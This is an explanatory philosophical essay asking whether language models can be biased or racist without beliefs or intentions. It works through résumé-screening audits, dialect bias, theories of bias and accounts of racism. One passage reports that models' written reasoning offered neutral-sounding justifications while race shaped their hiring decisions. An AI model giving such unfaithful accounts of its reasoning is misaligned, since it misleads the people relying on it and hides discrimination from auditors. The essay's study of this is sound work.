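# Can a language model be biased or racist without beliefs or intentions?

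## Discriminatory outputs and the questions they raise

A language model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text to continue text, and then usually trains further to answer and act as the developer wants. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and companies also use them to sort job applications. A model's output sometimes differs with the race of the person concerned, and people call such outputs biased or racist. When people use these words about one another, they often have a person's beliefs or intentions in mind. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is in dispute. Philosophers also disagree about what racism is. Some place it in ill will, others in belief or distorted thinking, and others in the way a society arranges its institutions. Whether a program that treats people differently by race counts as racist depends on which of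 these views one holds.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a language model to screen 100 résumés, each submitted twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans. The two versions are otherwise identical. The model advances 50 of the résumés under the first set of names and 35 under the second. Nobody at the employer or the company that developed the model wanted this difference.

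The set-up copies a method that economists have long used to test human employers. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, recount one experiment with more than 83,000 fictitious applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which firms got in touch by 2.1 percentage points. The invented gap of 15 points is far larger than that, and larger than the gaps researchers find in real models. Current models also often favour Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a very similar test on fourteen models, with about 24,000 pairs of applications for each. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names, by 2.12 points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current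 models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the names, and found no racial or gender difference that remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. The invented case is therefore a poor guide to what a given model will do, though it is still a clear example to reason with. Most of the puzzles it raises would also arise if the numbers were reversed, but the direction may matter to anyone who ties racism to the position of groups already worse off.

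Four questions tend to run together when people argue about a case like this one:

- Is the output discriminatory?
- Is the system biased?
- Is the system racist?
- Who is at fault?

An output is discriminatory if it treats or depicts people worse because of their race or another protected trait, or if it leaves a group defined by such a trait worse off without good reason. The résumé case meets this definition because, for at least 15 of the résumés, the white-named copy advanced and the Black-named copy did not. If a proper audit rules out chance variation, only the name can explain that difference. Showing this requires no theory of what goes on inside the model, but it does require comparing the copies, because a single rejection looks the same whether or not the name played a part.

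Bias is a systematic departure from a standard that a system ought to meet, so we can't say whether the screener is biased without naming the standard. Here the obvious one is that equal résumés should get equal decisions whatever the name at the top. Many biases have nothing to do with race. Favouring whichever candidate is listed first, for example, departs from a standard of merit, but nobody would call it racist. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates, those listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the same rankings.

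The phrase "racial bias" can mean several things. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they often gave vague reasons for concern or none at all. Researchers had used "racial bias" for programs that associate Black names with unpleasant words, where the concern is what those associations imply about Black people. They had also used it for programs that mark tweets as offensive when the tweets contain features of African American English, where the concern is how the program treats people who write that way.

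Whether the screener is racist depends on what racism is, so it can't be determined from the numbers alone. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) gives a parallel case about sexism, in which a woman named Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and is rejected by all three. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. The second professes egalitarian principles but finds that Mary just seems less suitable, for reasons that would not stand up to questioning. The third is a program, MatGPT, that has learned from records of which past students went on to successful careers. Johnson counts all three as cases of social bias, but someone who thinks sexism requires a certain attitude in the evaluator will hesitate to call the program sexist, and perhaps the well-meaning evaluator too.

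Finally, fault belongs to people and organisations for what they did or neglected to do. An employer who bought the screener and never tested it might be at fault even if software cannot be racist in any sense. A developer who tested carefully might be blameless for a discriminatory output that no one could have foreseen. A court can decide a claim that an algorithm discriminated without asking whether an algorithm can be a racist. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of this kind, which allege that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

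### How a language model is made

A developer builds a language model in two stages, and whoever deploys it adds their own instructions. Racial patterns can enter at each of these steps.

A developer first trains the language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast collection of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. If names common among Black Americans appear more often in the collection near words for poverty than near words for leadership, predictions that follow this pattern will be more accurate, so training reinforces the pattern even though no one wrote a rule about race. Gaps in the collection also matter. Studies that *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews found that the filters developers apply to training text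 disproportionately remove African American Language (the variety of English that other researchers call African American English). It makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests, so the developer trains it further on desired answers. People rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Often a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and helps rate the responses. These ratings can also carry racial patterns. *Dialect vs Demographics* also cites evidence that reward models often score text in African American Language lower. Developers use this further training to remove offensive behaviour too, with mixed success. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a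 2024 experiment in which researchers gave models text in African American English and in standard English. Training on human ratings had taught the models to avoid open racism when a prompt mentioned race, but their negative associations with the dialect remained.

The operator, here the employer, then writes instructions that describe the job, the model's role, and how selective to be. The model uses these instructions, the résumé, and the applicant's name to compute how likely "advance" and "reject" each are as the next word. A name that slightly shifts those probabilities can change the decision for a borderline applicant, but not for an outstanding or hopeless one.

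Wording that never mentions race can change how a model treats candidates of different races. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that several leading models showed little bias when given simple hiring prompts, but favoured Black and female candidates when the prompts included ordinary details. These details included a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, although every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. Removing candidates' names did not solve the problem, since models also responded to a mention of Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and no sign that race had played a part.

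It is therefore quite plausible that nobody in the résumé case wanted the result. The pattern could have come from the original text, the ratings, the employer's phrasing, or a mixture of these that would be hard to separate afterwards.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

The applicants the model passed over lost a chance at a job. Suppose the employer had also asked the model to describe each applicant in one line, and it had tended to write "natural leader" under white names and "hard worker" under Black ones. That would be a different kind of wrong, and it could occur even if the model advanced both groups equally. The usual terms for the two kinds go back to *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. A system causes a harm of allocation when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between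 groups, and a harm of representation when it depicts a group less favorably than others, demeans it, or fails to acknowledge that it exists.

*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes harms of allocation as transactional and harms of representation as slow processes that affect people's attitudes and are often a cause of unfair allocations. The link is plausible, but researchers have relied on it too readily. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers, of which 30 gave unfair allocation as a reason for concern and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. In many of the rest, researchers measured stereotypes and assumed that these would lead to lost jobs.

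A model that favours a group on one question may disfavour it on another. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the person's first name and asked yes-or-no questions about each. All 19 judged people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 percentage points on average. But 18 judged the same people less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average, and 18 judged them more aggressive, though the gap in aggressiveness was tiny and notable only for its consistency across models. An auditor who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

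Törnberg then removed the names and wrote the same self-introductions in standard English and in African American English. Every model rated the speaker of African American English less hireable, by about 30 points on average. The test used only 15 pairs of texts, but the gap is ten times as large as the one for names and in the opposite direction. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the form of bias that outsiders check most often but not less visible forms. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment examined only the models' outputs.

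Representational harms are harder to define than lost interviews. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does from the effect it has. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group are things a system does with words. The harm is the effect, which they define as further entrenching an unjust social hierarchy. They hold that this entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the words, while changes in readers' beliefs may come later. Taken literally, that would make a description harmful even if no one ever read it, which is hard to accept for a single note in a file but easier to accept for a system that writes millions of them.

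### Three accounts of racism and two ways of defining it

Philosophical accounts of what racism fundamentally is fall into three families. In volitional accounts, it is ill will towards people, or disregard for them, because of their race. In doxastic accounts (from the Greek for "belief"), it is a matter of what someone believes or of distorted thinking about race. In structural accounts, it is a matter of institutions, practices and social conditions that keep racial groups unequal. The philosopher Sally Haslanger's 2017 definition, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions (2022), is a structural account in which practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions together make up racism by reinforcing one another.

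Mitchell-Yellin (2018), in *A View of Racism*, groups the ill-will and belief families together as the "moral view", contrasts it with a "political view" centred on institutions, and observes that careful versions of each mostly agree about which things are racist. A defender of the moral view can call a school system racist because bigots once shaped its rules, and a defender of the political view can call a person racist because unjust institutions shaped that person's attitudes. They disagree about whether personal racism explains institutional racism or the reverse. This question is pressing for language models, even if it seems academic for people and schools, because a model may contribute to racial inequality while having no attitudes at all.

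1000-Word Philosophy's *Racism* (2026) distinguishes two goals someone may have in asking what racism is. The descriptive goal is to capture how most people use the word "racist", and the revisionary goal is to find a definition that serves some purpose, such as explaining society or changing it. Shiao and Woody (2020), in *The Meaning of “Racism”*, found that sociologists use the word for individual attitudes, shared cultural patterns of thought, existing racial inequalities, and the processes that create or maintain those inequalities. Merriam-Webster's editors revised their definition in 2020, after an exchange with a reader named Kennedy Mitchum and that summer's Black Lives Matter protests. According to Noba's *Psychology of Racism*, the revision kept an entry on individual belief and added an explicit mention of systemic oppression.

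*Gender and Race* (Haslanger 2000) is the best-known defence of the revisionary approach. One can ask what our concept of a thing is, or what kind of thing our words pick out. One can also ask what we need the concept for, and then define it to serve that purpose. Haslanger calls this last project "analytical" and accepts that it involves some stipulation. But to keep the old word, Haslanger argues, a new definition should preserve the word's central functions, for instance by still helping to explain the core cases people use it for. The change must also be politically defensible, given its goals and likely effects. Johnson treats "bias" similarly, as a messy everyday word that theorists may replace with a sharper one if the sharper one proves useful.

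Some writers doubt that a better definition of racism would achieve much. In *(Re-)Defining Racism*, Alberto Urquidez argues that philosophers should stop trying to describe racism and ask how the concept ought to work for anti-racist ends. A reviewer of the book, in *Something More Than Words*, doubts that Urquidez has explained how to get from criticizing a definition to acting against racism.

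The two goals call for different evidence, and disputes about software often confuse them. Suppose competent speakers would withdraw "the screener is racist", or say they had been speaking loosely, on learning that no one involved bore anyone ill will. That reaction counts against the sentence if it is a claim about what "racist" already means. It counts for much less if the sentence is a proposal about how to use the word from now on, which has to be justified by its results. Calling the screener racist might get an employer to treat a 15-point gap as an injustice instead of a technical fault. It might also direct anger at a program and away from the people who chose to use it.

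## Bias in systems that have no mind

People call coins, opinion polls and bathroom scales biased without thinking they have minds. It may therefore be easier to show that a language model is biased than that it is racist. Two theories of bias dominate the recent philosophical discussion. Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson defend the functional account, which defines a bias as whatever leads a system to one answer when its evidence leaves several open. Thomas Kelly defends the norm-theoretic account, which defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm. Both accounts are proposals for a more useful concept of bias, so a few examples that fit poorly don't refute either one, though they do show what each is useful for.

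### Bias as a way of settling open questions

Anything that learns faces the problem that limited evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination. On the functional account, a bias is an assumption, not itself drawn from the evidence, that systematically steers a system toward some of those conclusions over others. Calling something a bias in this sense is not a criticism, because nobody could learn from experience without such assumptions.

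Johnson gives an example from vision. When people look at two shaded discs on a page, one lighter at the top and the other lighter at the bottom, most see the first as a bump and the second as a hollow. The retina receives only a flat pattern of light and dark, which would be the same if the first disc were a hollow lit from below, or if both discs were flat, as they are. People see a bump and a hollow because human vision has a built-in assumption that light comes from above, as it usually does where humans evolved. Johnson imagines deep-sea creatures whose light comes from cracks in the seabed, and suggests that they would see the bump and the hollow the other way round. Vision scientists had to work out this assumption from experiments, because nobody discovers it by introspection.

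Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, made a similar argument about machines in 1980. Suppose a program has to learn which applicants to accept from three yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether the person has a degree. There are eight possible combinations of answers, and the program's records cover five of them. A rule could accept or reject applicants with each of the other three, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules fit the records perfectly. For each missing combination, four of these rules accept the applicant and four reject, so the records alone give no reason to predict either result. The program needs a further assumption, for instance that applicants who share most features should get the same answer. Mitchell called such assumptions inductive biases and argued that no program can generalise without them.

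An inductive bias that is harmless in one task can produce a stereotype in another. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes a program that classifies each new case by a vote among the most similar cases in its records. Given the lengths and widths of skis and snowboards, it answers "snowboard" if four of the five nearest matches are snowboards. If an engineer instead gives it people's ages, with each person labeled good or bad with computers, and most of the older people are labeled "bad", the program will give that label to nearly every new older person it classifies, even though its code contains nothing about what older people can do.

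The records might be skewed because the engineer collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media, or because the person who labelled them was prejudiced. But a carefully collected, accurately labelled sample could show the same pattern if older people had been given fewer chances to learn. Johnson thinks this unequal opportunity causes many of the real cases, and better data collection would not remove it.

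The program MatGPT rejected Mary's application to study mathematics because she didn't resemble past students who did well, most of whom were men. Mr. T, an evaluator who wrote books claiming that women are worse at abstract thought, relies on an explicit belief. Ms. O, who says she believes in equality, makes an automatic association that she doesn't notice. All three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", and on the functional account this shared step is the bias. The mechanism behind it can vary, just as a clock can run on a spring or a battery.

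Theories that equate a bias with a stored belief or attitude fit Mr. T best. Johnson argues in *The Structure of Bias* that they miss biases that affect how someone treats other people without being represented anywhere in that person's mind. For example, a chess player might choose every move deliberately, always bring the queen out early, and still be surprised when an opponent complains about the pattern, because the player never had it in mind. An argument might change Mr. T's mind, but MatGPT has no belief about women to argue with, so its developer would have to change the records or the way it measures similarity.

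### Bias as departure from a norm

Kelly's 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* defines bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The norm must be genuine, rather than a convention or a statistical average. In a review of the book, Kishore (2024) gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts every booking except those from Black women, which he cancels on one pretext or another. He consistently breaks a genuine moral norm against discrimination.

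Without the pattern, the screener would make errors but would not be biased. Suppose that, in the invented résumé case, it had advanced 15 applicants only under the white name and another 15 only under the Black name. In all 30 cases it would have broken the rule that equal résumés should get equal decisions, but it would not have favoured either set of names. These errors would still give an employer good reason to stop using it.

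Kelly also denies that people are the basic case of bias and that programs and procedures are called biased only by extension. A person is biased because of something else about them, such as a biased belief. A process can be biased when its outcome is not, and vice versa. A pollster who interviews people in only one city is using a biased method, but, as Public Discourse (2023) notes, the sample will be unbiased if the city happens to be representative of the country. By the same reasoning, a screener that treated one batch of applicants evenly might still be biased.

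This account is attractive partly because it explains why accusations of bias so often lead to counter-accusations. If bias is departure from a norm, two people who disagree about the norm will each see the other as biased. The account also explains why people rarely find bias in themselves, since they check their own conduct against norms they already accept.

### A loaded coin, a mispronounced name and a hungry donkey

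A coin that lands heads 60% of the time departs from the standard set by fair coins, so it fits Kelly's definition. Since nobody thinks worse of the coin, Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "biased", which implies criticism, from a non-pejorative sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the second sense. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, answers that people who call a coin biased are not all misusing the word. The functional account seems to have more trouble with the coin, because a coin has no evidence and reaches no conclusion. A language model that screens résumés does take in evidence and produce a verdict, so the functional account can cover it even if it does not cover coins.

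Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" systematically departs from a norm but isn't biased against anybody or anything, which poses a different problem for Kelly's definition. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Bias* adds the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and so regularly penalises the attacking player when the defender is at fault. The mistake affects both teams equally. The referee is biased on Kelly's definition, but "incompetent" seems the better word. Kelly replies that the definition is meant to capture what is theoretically important about bias and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer objects that the definition would also count someone who regularly commits the same logical fallacy as biased, which departs seriously from ordinary usage.

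The definition therefore seems too broad, and Kelly's own work suggests how to narrow it. Kelly observes that most of the standard examples of bias break a norm of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. The Uber driver and a referee who calls fouls on only one team break this norm, but the mispronouncer and the confused referee do not. Likewise, a language model that made the same arithmetic mistake for every user would be faulty but not biased against anyone.

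Symmetry is not always a genuine norm, however. Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical example, stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A sensible donkey would pick one. If it always picked the left bale, it would systematically treat like cases differently but do nothing wrong. The functional account easily covers this case, because the donkey's leftward tendency settles a choice that the evidence leaves open.

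Johnson concludes from such cases that the two theories converge, because breaking symmetry is one way to settle an open question. Kelly disagrees, arguing that many typical biases are not best understood as responses to underdetermination. If Mary had outstanding grades and an evaluator ignored them, the bias would consist in disregarding clear evidence. Johnson has suggested that such biases may have evolved from capacities for dealing with open questions, but admits that it is hard to say which questions. That suggestion explains where a bias might have come from, but doesn't address Kelly's description of what is wrong with it.

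The two theories explain different things about the résumé screener. A résumé never settles how well someone will do a job, so the model needs some inductive bias to reach any verdict, and the functional account describes how a name could come to influence that verdict. No such bias is needed to judge that two résumés identical except for the name deserve the same verdict, and the norm-theoretic account explains what is wrong with giving them different ones.

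### Dr. R and the proxy problem

Johnson adds a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who looks only at standardised test scores and deliberately avoids information about gender. Dr. R rejects Mary because she scored poorly. No belief about women affects Dr. R's decision, and Dr. R doesn't know that Mary is a woman.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally able. Applicants who can afford a preparation course score 80, the others score 70, and Dr. R admits everyone above 75. If 60 of the men and 30 of the women can afford the course, Dr. R admits twice as many men as women. The score is acting as a proxy for gender. A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected trait and can stand in for it in a decision. Postcodes can be a proxy for race.

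On the functional account, whether something is a bias depends partly on the surroundings it reflects. Johnson argues that if unequal access to preparation explains both the women's lower scores and Dr. R's tendency to exclude them, we can count the procedure as biased against women. On Kelly's account, we can't say whether it is biased until we name the norm we are judging it by. Dr. R follows one symmetry norm by giving applicants with equal scores the same decision, but breaks another because equally able applicants get different decisions. The dispute about Dr. R is therefore largely about which of these norms is genuine in admissions, and auditors face the same choice when they set a standard for bias.

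Hiding the protected trait doesn't remove a bias that works through proxies, a difficulty Johnson calls the proxy problem. Removing the proxy as well may not help, because a program can often use another. For example, one model reacted to a mention of Morehouse College after researchers had removed the applicants' names.

Proxies also tend to be informative. In the invented numbers, the scores are unrelated to ability, so Dr. R could ignore them without losing any information about it. Real scores are usually somewhat related to ability, and an evaluator who ignores them will probably make more mistakes about who would do well. Sometimes the injustice itself makes the proxy accurate. If students who could afford preparation can also afford tutors later, their scores will predict success partly because they are richer. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.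 A developer can change the training data or block certain inputs, which is comparatively easy, but the fix tends not to last. Offering every applicant free preparation would change the pattern that the program learns from, but would be harder to arrange. Johnson expects a lasting remedy to need both.

### Why bias requires neither belief nor intention

Put together, the two theories support an argument that a system can be biased even if it believes nothing and nobody intended the result:

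1. A system is biased if it systematically departs from a genuine norm that requires it to treat relevantly similar cases alike.
2. A system can systematically treat members of one group worse because of how it turns inputs into outputs, without having any belief about the group and without anyone intending it.
3. Some genuine norms of equal treatment apply to decisions whatever produces them and whatever anyone intended.
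4. Some systems of the kind described in premise 2 break norms of the kind described in premise 3.
5. So some systems are biased although they have no belief about the group and nobody intended the bias.

Premise 1 comes from Kelly, but it is restricted to equal treatment because of the mispronunciation case. The word "genuine" excludes the donkey, which has no obligation to either bale. Premise 2 comes from Johnson, and the program that sorts people by age establishes it.

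Premise 4 has to be tested, and the answer varies by model and task. Several current models show little or no gap between Black and white names, but every model in Törnberg's dialect test showed a large gap between dialects. Inquiries into bias also normally begin with results. Asma, in *The Nature of Bias in Decision-Making*, points out that we recognise bias in problematic decisions before we look for a psychological state or mechanism behind them.

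Neither theory supplies premise 3, and a critic should attack it. The critic might argue that norms apply only to agents who can understand and follow them, so a program can no more break a norm of fairness than a falling rock can break a law against assault. But some standards clearly apply to things that can't follow them. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy is inaccurate, because its purpose is to report weight. A résumé screener also has a purpose, and choosing between identical applications by name defeats it. For the moral norm, one can say that it binds the employer, who must not let applicants' chances depend on their race, and that the screener's decisions fail to meet it. Even if only a manager can be ashamed, an applicant who lost an interview because of a name has the same complaint about the decision whether a manager or a program made it.

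By this argument, someone can call a language model biased without first settling whether the model has beliefs. The argument doesn't support calling any model racist unless racism is itself a kind of bias, as it is on at least one belief-based account of racism.

### Bias and contested theories of justice

Calling a system biased usually implies that someone ought to fix it or stop using it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) argues that such demands often rest on a disputed theory of justice. In one example, a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. Differences in income, assets, education and credit history fully explain the gap, but discrimination has held the minority back in all of these. Some people will call the algorithm biased because it adds to an unjust inequality, while others will say that it predicts repayment accurately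 and that the injustice lies elsewhere.

The paper proposes that activists, regulators and others who use public pressure may demand something only if nobody could reasonably disagree that it is required. It argues that demanding anything else is authoritarian. Suppose human graders detect 90% of cases of a serious eye disease, while an algorithm detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would object to the new inequality, but someone who thinks justice only requires decent care for all would not, since both groups are better off than before. Under the paper's proposal, a campaigner should therefore not call this algorithm biased. If the algorithm detected only 89% of cases in the first group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and its unrestricted use would be unjust under every reasonable theory of justice.

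A second part of the objection is that using an algorithm may contribute to injustice without the user doing anything wrong. The algorithm that detects 97% might slightly widen an existing gap in referrals if members of the first group were less often able to afford time off work to be screened, but low wages and job discrimination may not be the responsibility of a doctor who uses it. Under the paper's definition, an algorithm is therefore biased only if it is less accurate for the group in question, its use is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable standard, and nobody could reasonably deny that the injustice involves its users shirking their responsibilities.

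This objection threatens the charge against Dr. R much more than the charge against the résumé screener. The paper itself treats an algorithm that rejects Black job applicants while accepting similarly qualified white ones as clearly biased. It argues that even libertarians who oppose laws against private discrimination can support social pressure against it. It also exempts a company that decides for itself that its algorithm is too biased to use.

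Its general requirement is harder to accept. Whenever reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one prevails, so people who suffer under an arrangement that a permissive theory allows may not publicly demand its reform. The paper tries to soften this by counting a disagreement as reasonable only if it would survive flawless reasoning and equally good evidence on both sides. But people who reason carefully also disagree about whether public demands have to meet such a requirement, so it is unclear whether the requirement meets its own standard. A more modest lesson is that anyone who calls a system biased should name the norm it violates. For example, people with different theories of justice can check the claim that a system advances fewer of the same résumés under Black names.

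### The algorithm and its data

In June 2020, Twitter users shared the output of a program for sharpening blurred photographs. It had turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program trained on Senegalese faces would make everyone look African. On this view, the algorithm itself is neutral.

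Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, answers that "algorithm" can mean a piece of pure mathematics, a set of rules for a particular task, or a whole computer system in its social setting. Nobody thinks that pure mathematics such as addition is racist, but a set of rules for a task can be discriminatory even when the data contains no mistakes. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The names were correct, so there was no error in the data to fix. When a university used the same ordering to divide students among exam halls, nearly everyone in the last group was Asian, but nobody was disadvantaged because the halls were equally good.

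If the shortage of teachers did the harm and the alphabet was incidental, that supports Stinson's claim that we have to judge the rule together with the task. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is from who is responsible for it. Bias can enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or put it to use, and finding it in the data doesn't show whether the people who collected the data were careless.

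Algorithm and data are harder to separate in a trained language model, because its billions of parameters result from running a training procedure on text. Repairing the model requires knowing how much the algorithm and the data each contributed, but checking whether its decisions are biased only requires comparing them with the norm.

### Replacing bias with position

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, accept that the term "bias" works for systems that make decisions, where a law or a benchmark sets the standard, but argue that it doesn't work for the general use of language models. When a user asks for an essay or an opinion, there is often no decision to audit and no neutral text to compare the answer with, yet calling the answer biased suggests that an unbiased one was available.

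They propose speaking of a model's positionality instead. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge, where it means the social and intellectual position from which someone sees and speaks. A model's position builds up in layers: the text developers collect, further training, the operator's instructions, the application around the model, and the conversation itself. Attempts to change one layer can have unintended effects, as when filters removed African American English from training text. Developers who present their models as neutral make these choices harder to see and challenge.

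Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no life from which to acquire a standpoint and can't answer for what it produces. But they argue that users treat its output as speech anyway, and often trust it too much. Asking where the output comes from is meant to correct that trust, and it doesn't require believing that the model is a speaker.

The proposal suits some requests very well. There is no neutral answer to whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*, so it is more useful to ask what shaped a model's preference than to measure its error. But the argument depends on a sharper boundary between decisions and open-ended text than actually exists. If an employer asks a model for a one-line description of each applicant, nobody can say what the perfect description would be, but a researcher can change only the name and compare the results. This comparison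 tests for equal treatment, which does not require a neutral description. The functional sense of bias also still applies, since it never depended on a neutral reference point.

The concept of a position cannot fully replace the concept of bias. A model that writes "natural leader" under white names and "hard worker" under Black ones has a position, but so does a model that describes both groups in the same terms. A critic who objects only to the first model has to appeal to a norm about how to treat people.

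## Racism as ill will or disregard

A screener that prefers one set of names breaks a norm of equal treatment, whatever anyone feels about the applicants. On volitional accounts of racism, the screener counts as racist only if someone wishes people ill, or cares too little about them, because of their race. Jorge Garcia, a philosopher at Boston College, has defended the best-known such account since publishing *The Heart of Racism* in 1996.

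### What Garcia requires

Garcia wants a definition that fits how people now use the word and explains what is wrong with racism. Garcia's 1996 definition, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014), describes racism as a form of "morally insufficient (i.e., vicious) concern or respect for some others". This attitude infects what people do when they try to injure others because of their race, or when they take too little care not to injure them because the interests of people of that race matter little to them.

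Garcia (2018), in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, distinguishes five such attitudes. Suppose a mayor learns that the tap water in a mostly Black district is unsafe. The mayor might be glad, might not care, or might care too little to fix the water before repainting the town hall. The mayor might also feel sorry for the residents but never act, or replace the pipes but treat the residents like children who don't need to be consulted. On Garcia's account, the mayor is racist in each case if the residents' race explains the attitude.

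Only the first of these mayors wants anyone to suffer. The others count as racist because Garcia thinks virtue consists in caring about other people's good, and a person can fall far short of that without hating anybody. For him, racism is therefore always a vice. It is contrary to benevolence, and often to justice too, because it denies people respect they have a right to. The attitude itself is wrong, so a bigot too isolated to hurt anyone is still a racist. A policy that harms a racial group is racist only if it is connected to a racist attitude.

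Garcia also holds that discriminating "because of race", in the morally important sense, requires race to be part of somebody's reason for acting, though the person may not be aware of it. A cause is not enough. Striking a match causes it to light, but the match has no reason for lighting. In the invented résumé case, the name causes rejections, but nobody treats it as a reason, so Garcia would not call this racial discrimination. US law uses the term "disparate impact" for a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification, and Garcia considers such an impact morally irrelevant in itself. The direction of the gap also makes no difference. A developer who overcorrected a model until it slightly favoured Black names would not thereby be racist towards white applicants, because favouring one group need not involve ill will or indifference towards another.

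### How attitudes infect acts and institutions

On this view, only persons can discriminate, whether individually or as a group acting together. Laws, customs and institutions are racist in a derivative sense, when people's racist attitudes have shaped them. Under this "infection model", Garcia says racism can enter an institution when people design it, set it up, first put its policies into practice, carry them out later, or keep it going. Keeping it going includes not bothering, for racist reasons, to repair it.

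Garcia thinks an infected institution can remain racist after the racists who made it are gone. He describes officials who keep applying a policy without understanding that its creators meant it to hold a racial group back, and he doubts that the policy must keep doing harm for the institution to remain racist. Someone without any racial ill will can also act in a racist way, in an extended sense, by giving in to people who do have it, though Garcia thinks such a person is less blameworthy.

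The legal scholar Charles Lawrence once asked whether a bus or subway fare increase might be institutional racism, since Black residents of American cities are more often poor and depend more on public transport. Garcia answers that the effects alone don't determine whether it is. He argues that it is racist of voters or their representatives to maintain the increase if they can see the obvious harm and refuse to act out of a racist lack of concern for Black people.

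Racist disregard requires more than knowledge of the harm, because the lack of concern has to depend on race. A council that would ignore the same hardship among poor white passengers is callous but not racist. *Putting Racism Back in the Head* (Scott, 2025) gives the example of a nervous white cyclist who keeps swerving onto the pavement in a mostly Black neighbourhood, where everyone he hits is Black. He would hit just as many white people in a white neighbourhood, so he is reckless but not racist. He would be racist if some racial attitude made him less careful here than he would be among white pedestrians.

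Garcia also allows a use of "racist" that doesn't depend on tracing a thing's origin. A belief can be racist in the sense that holding it is characteristic of racists, and Garcia's *A Volitional Account of Racist Beliefs, Contamination, and Objects* (2018) extends this idea to physical and abstract objects. Fischer points out in *Racism as Civic Vice* that the word "healthy" works similarly, since many things besides people are healthy, but only through some relation to people's health. Fischer ties racist character to the political values of racial supremacy rather than to ill will, and includes algorithms among the things that can be racist by relation.

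### Antipathy, inferiorising and disrespect

Blum (2002), in *I'm Not a Racist, But…*, agrees with Garcia that racism is a grave moral failing but finds two forms of it. Antipathy covers racial hatred and hostility, and inferiorising means treating or regarding a racial group as inferior. Either can occur without the other. Some slave owners felt kindly towards people they considered inferior, and some people who hate Asians or Jews resent them as too successful. The supposed inferiority has to concern something fundamental, such as intelligence or moral character. In his notes, Blum says that believing one group to be naturally worse at badminton is not racist.

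Blum reserves the word "racist" for serious wrongs, so it doesn't cover much of the harm done to racial groups. Ms. Verano, a fictional schoolteacher, doesn't dislike Black people or think them inferior, but she is uneasy with Black parents. She listens to them less well at meetings, learns less about their children, and so does less for those children than for the rest of the class. Blum denies that she is a racist or acts from racist motives, but still thinks such failings deserve concern. A language model that handles African American English badly is more like Ms. Verano than like a bigot. Blum worries that people whose only word for racial wrongs is "racist" will either call cases like Ms. Verano's racist or dismiss them.

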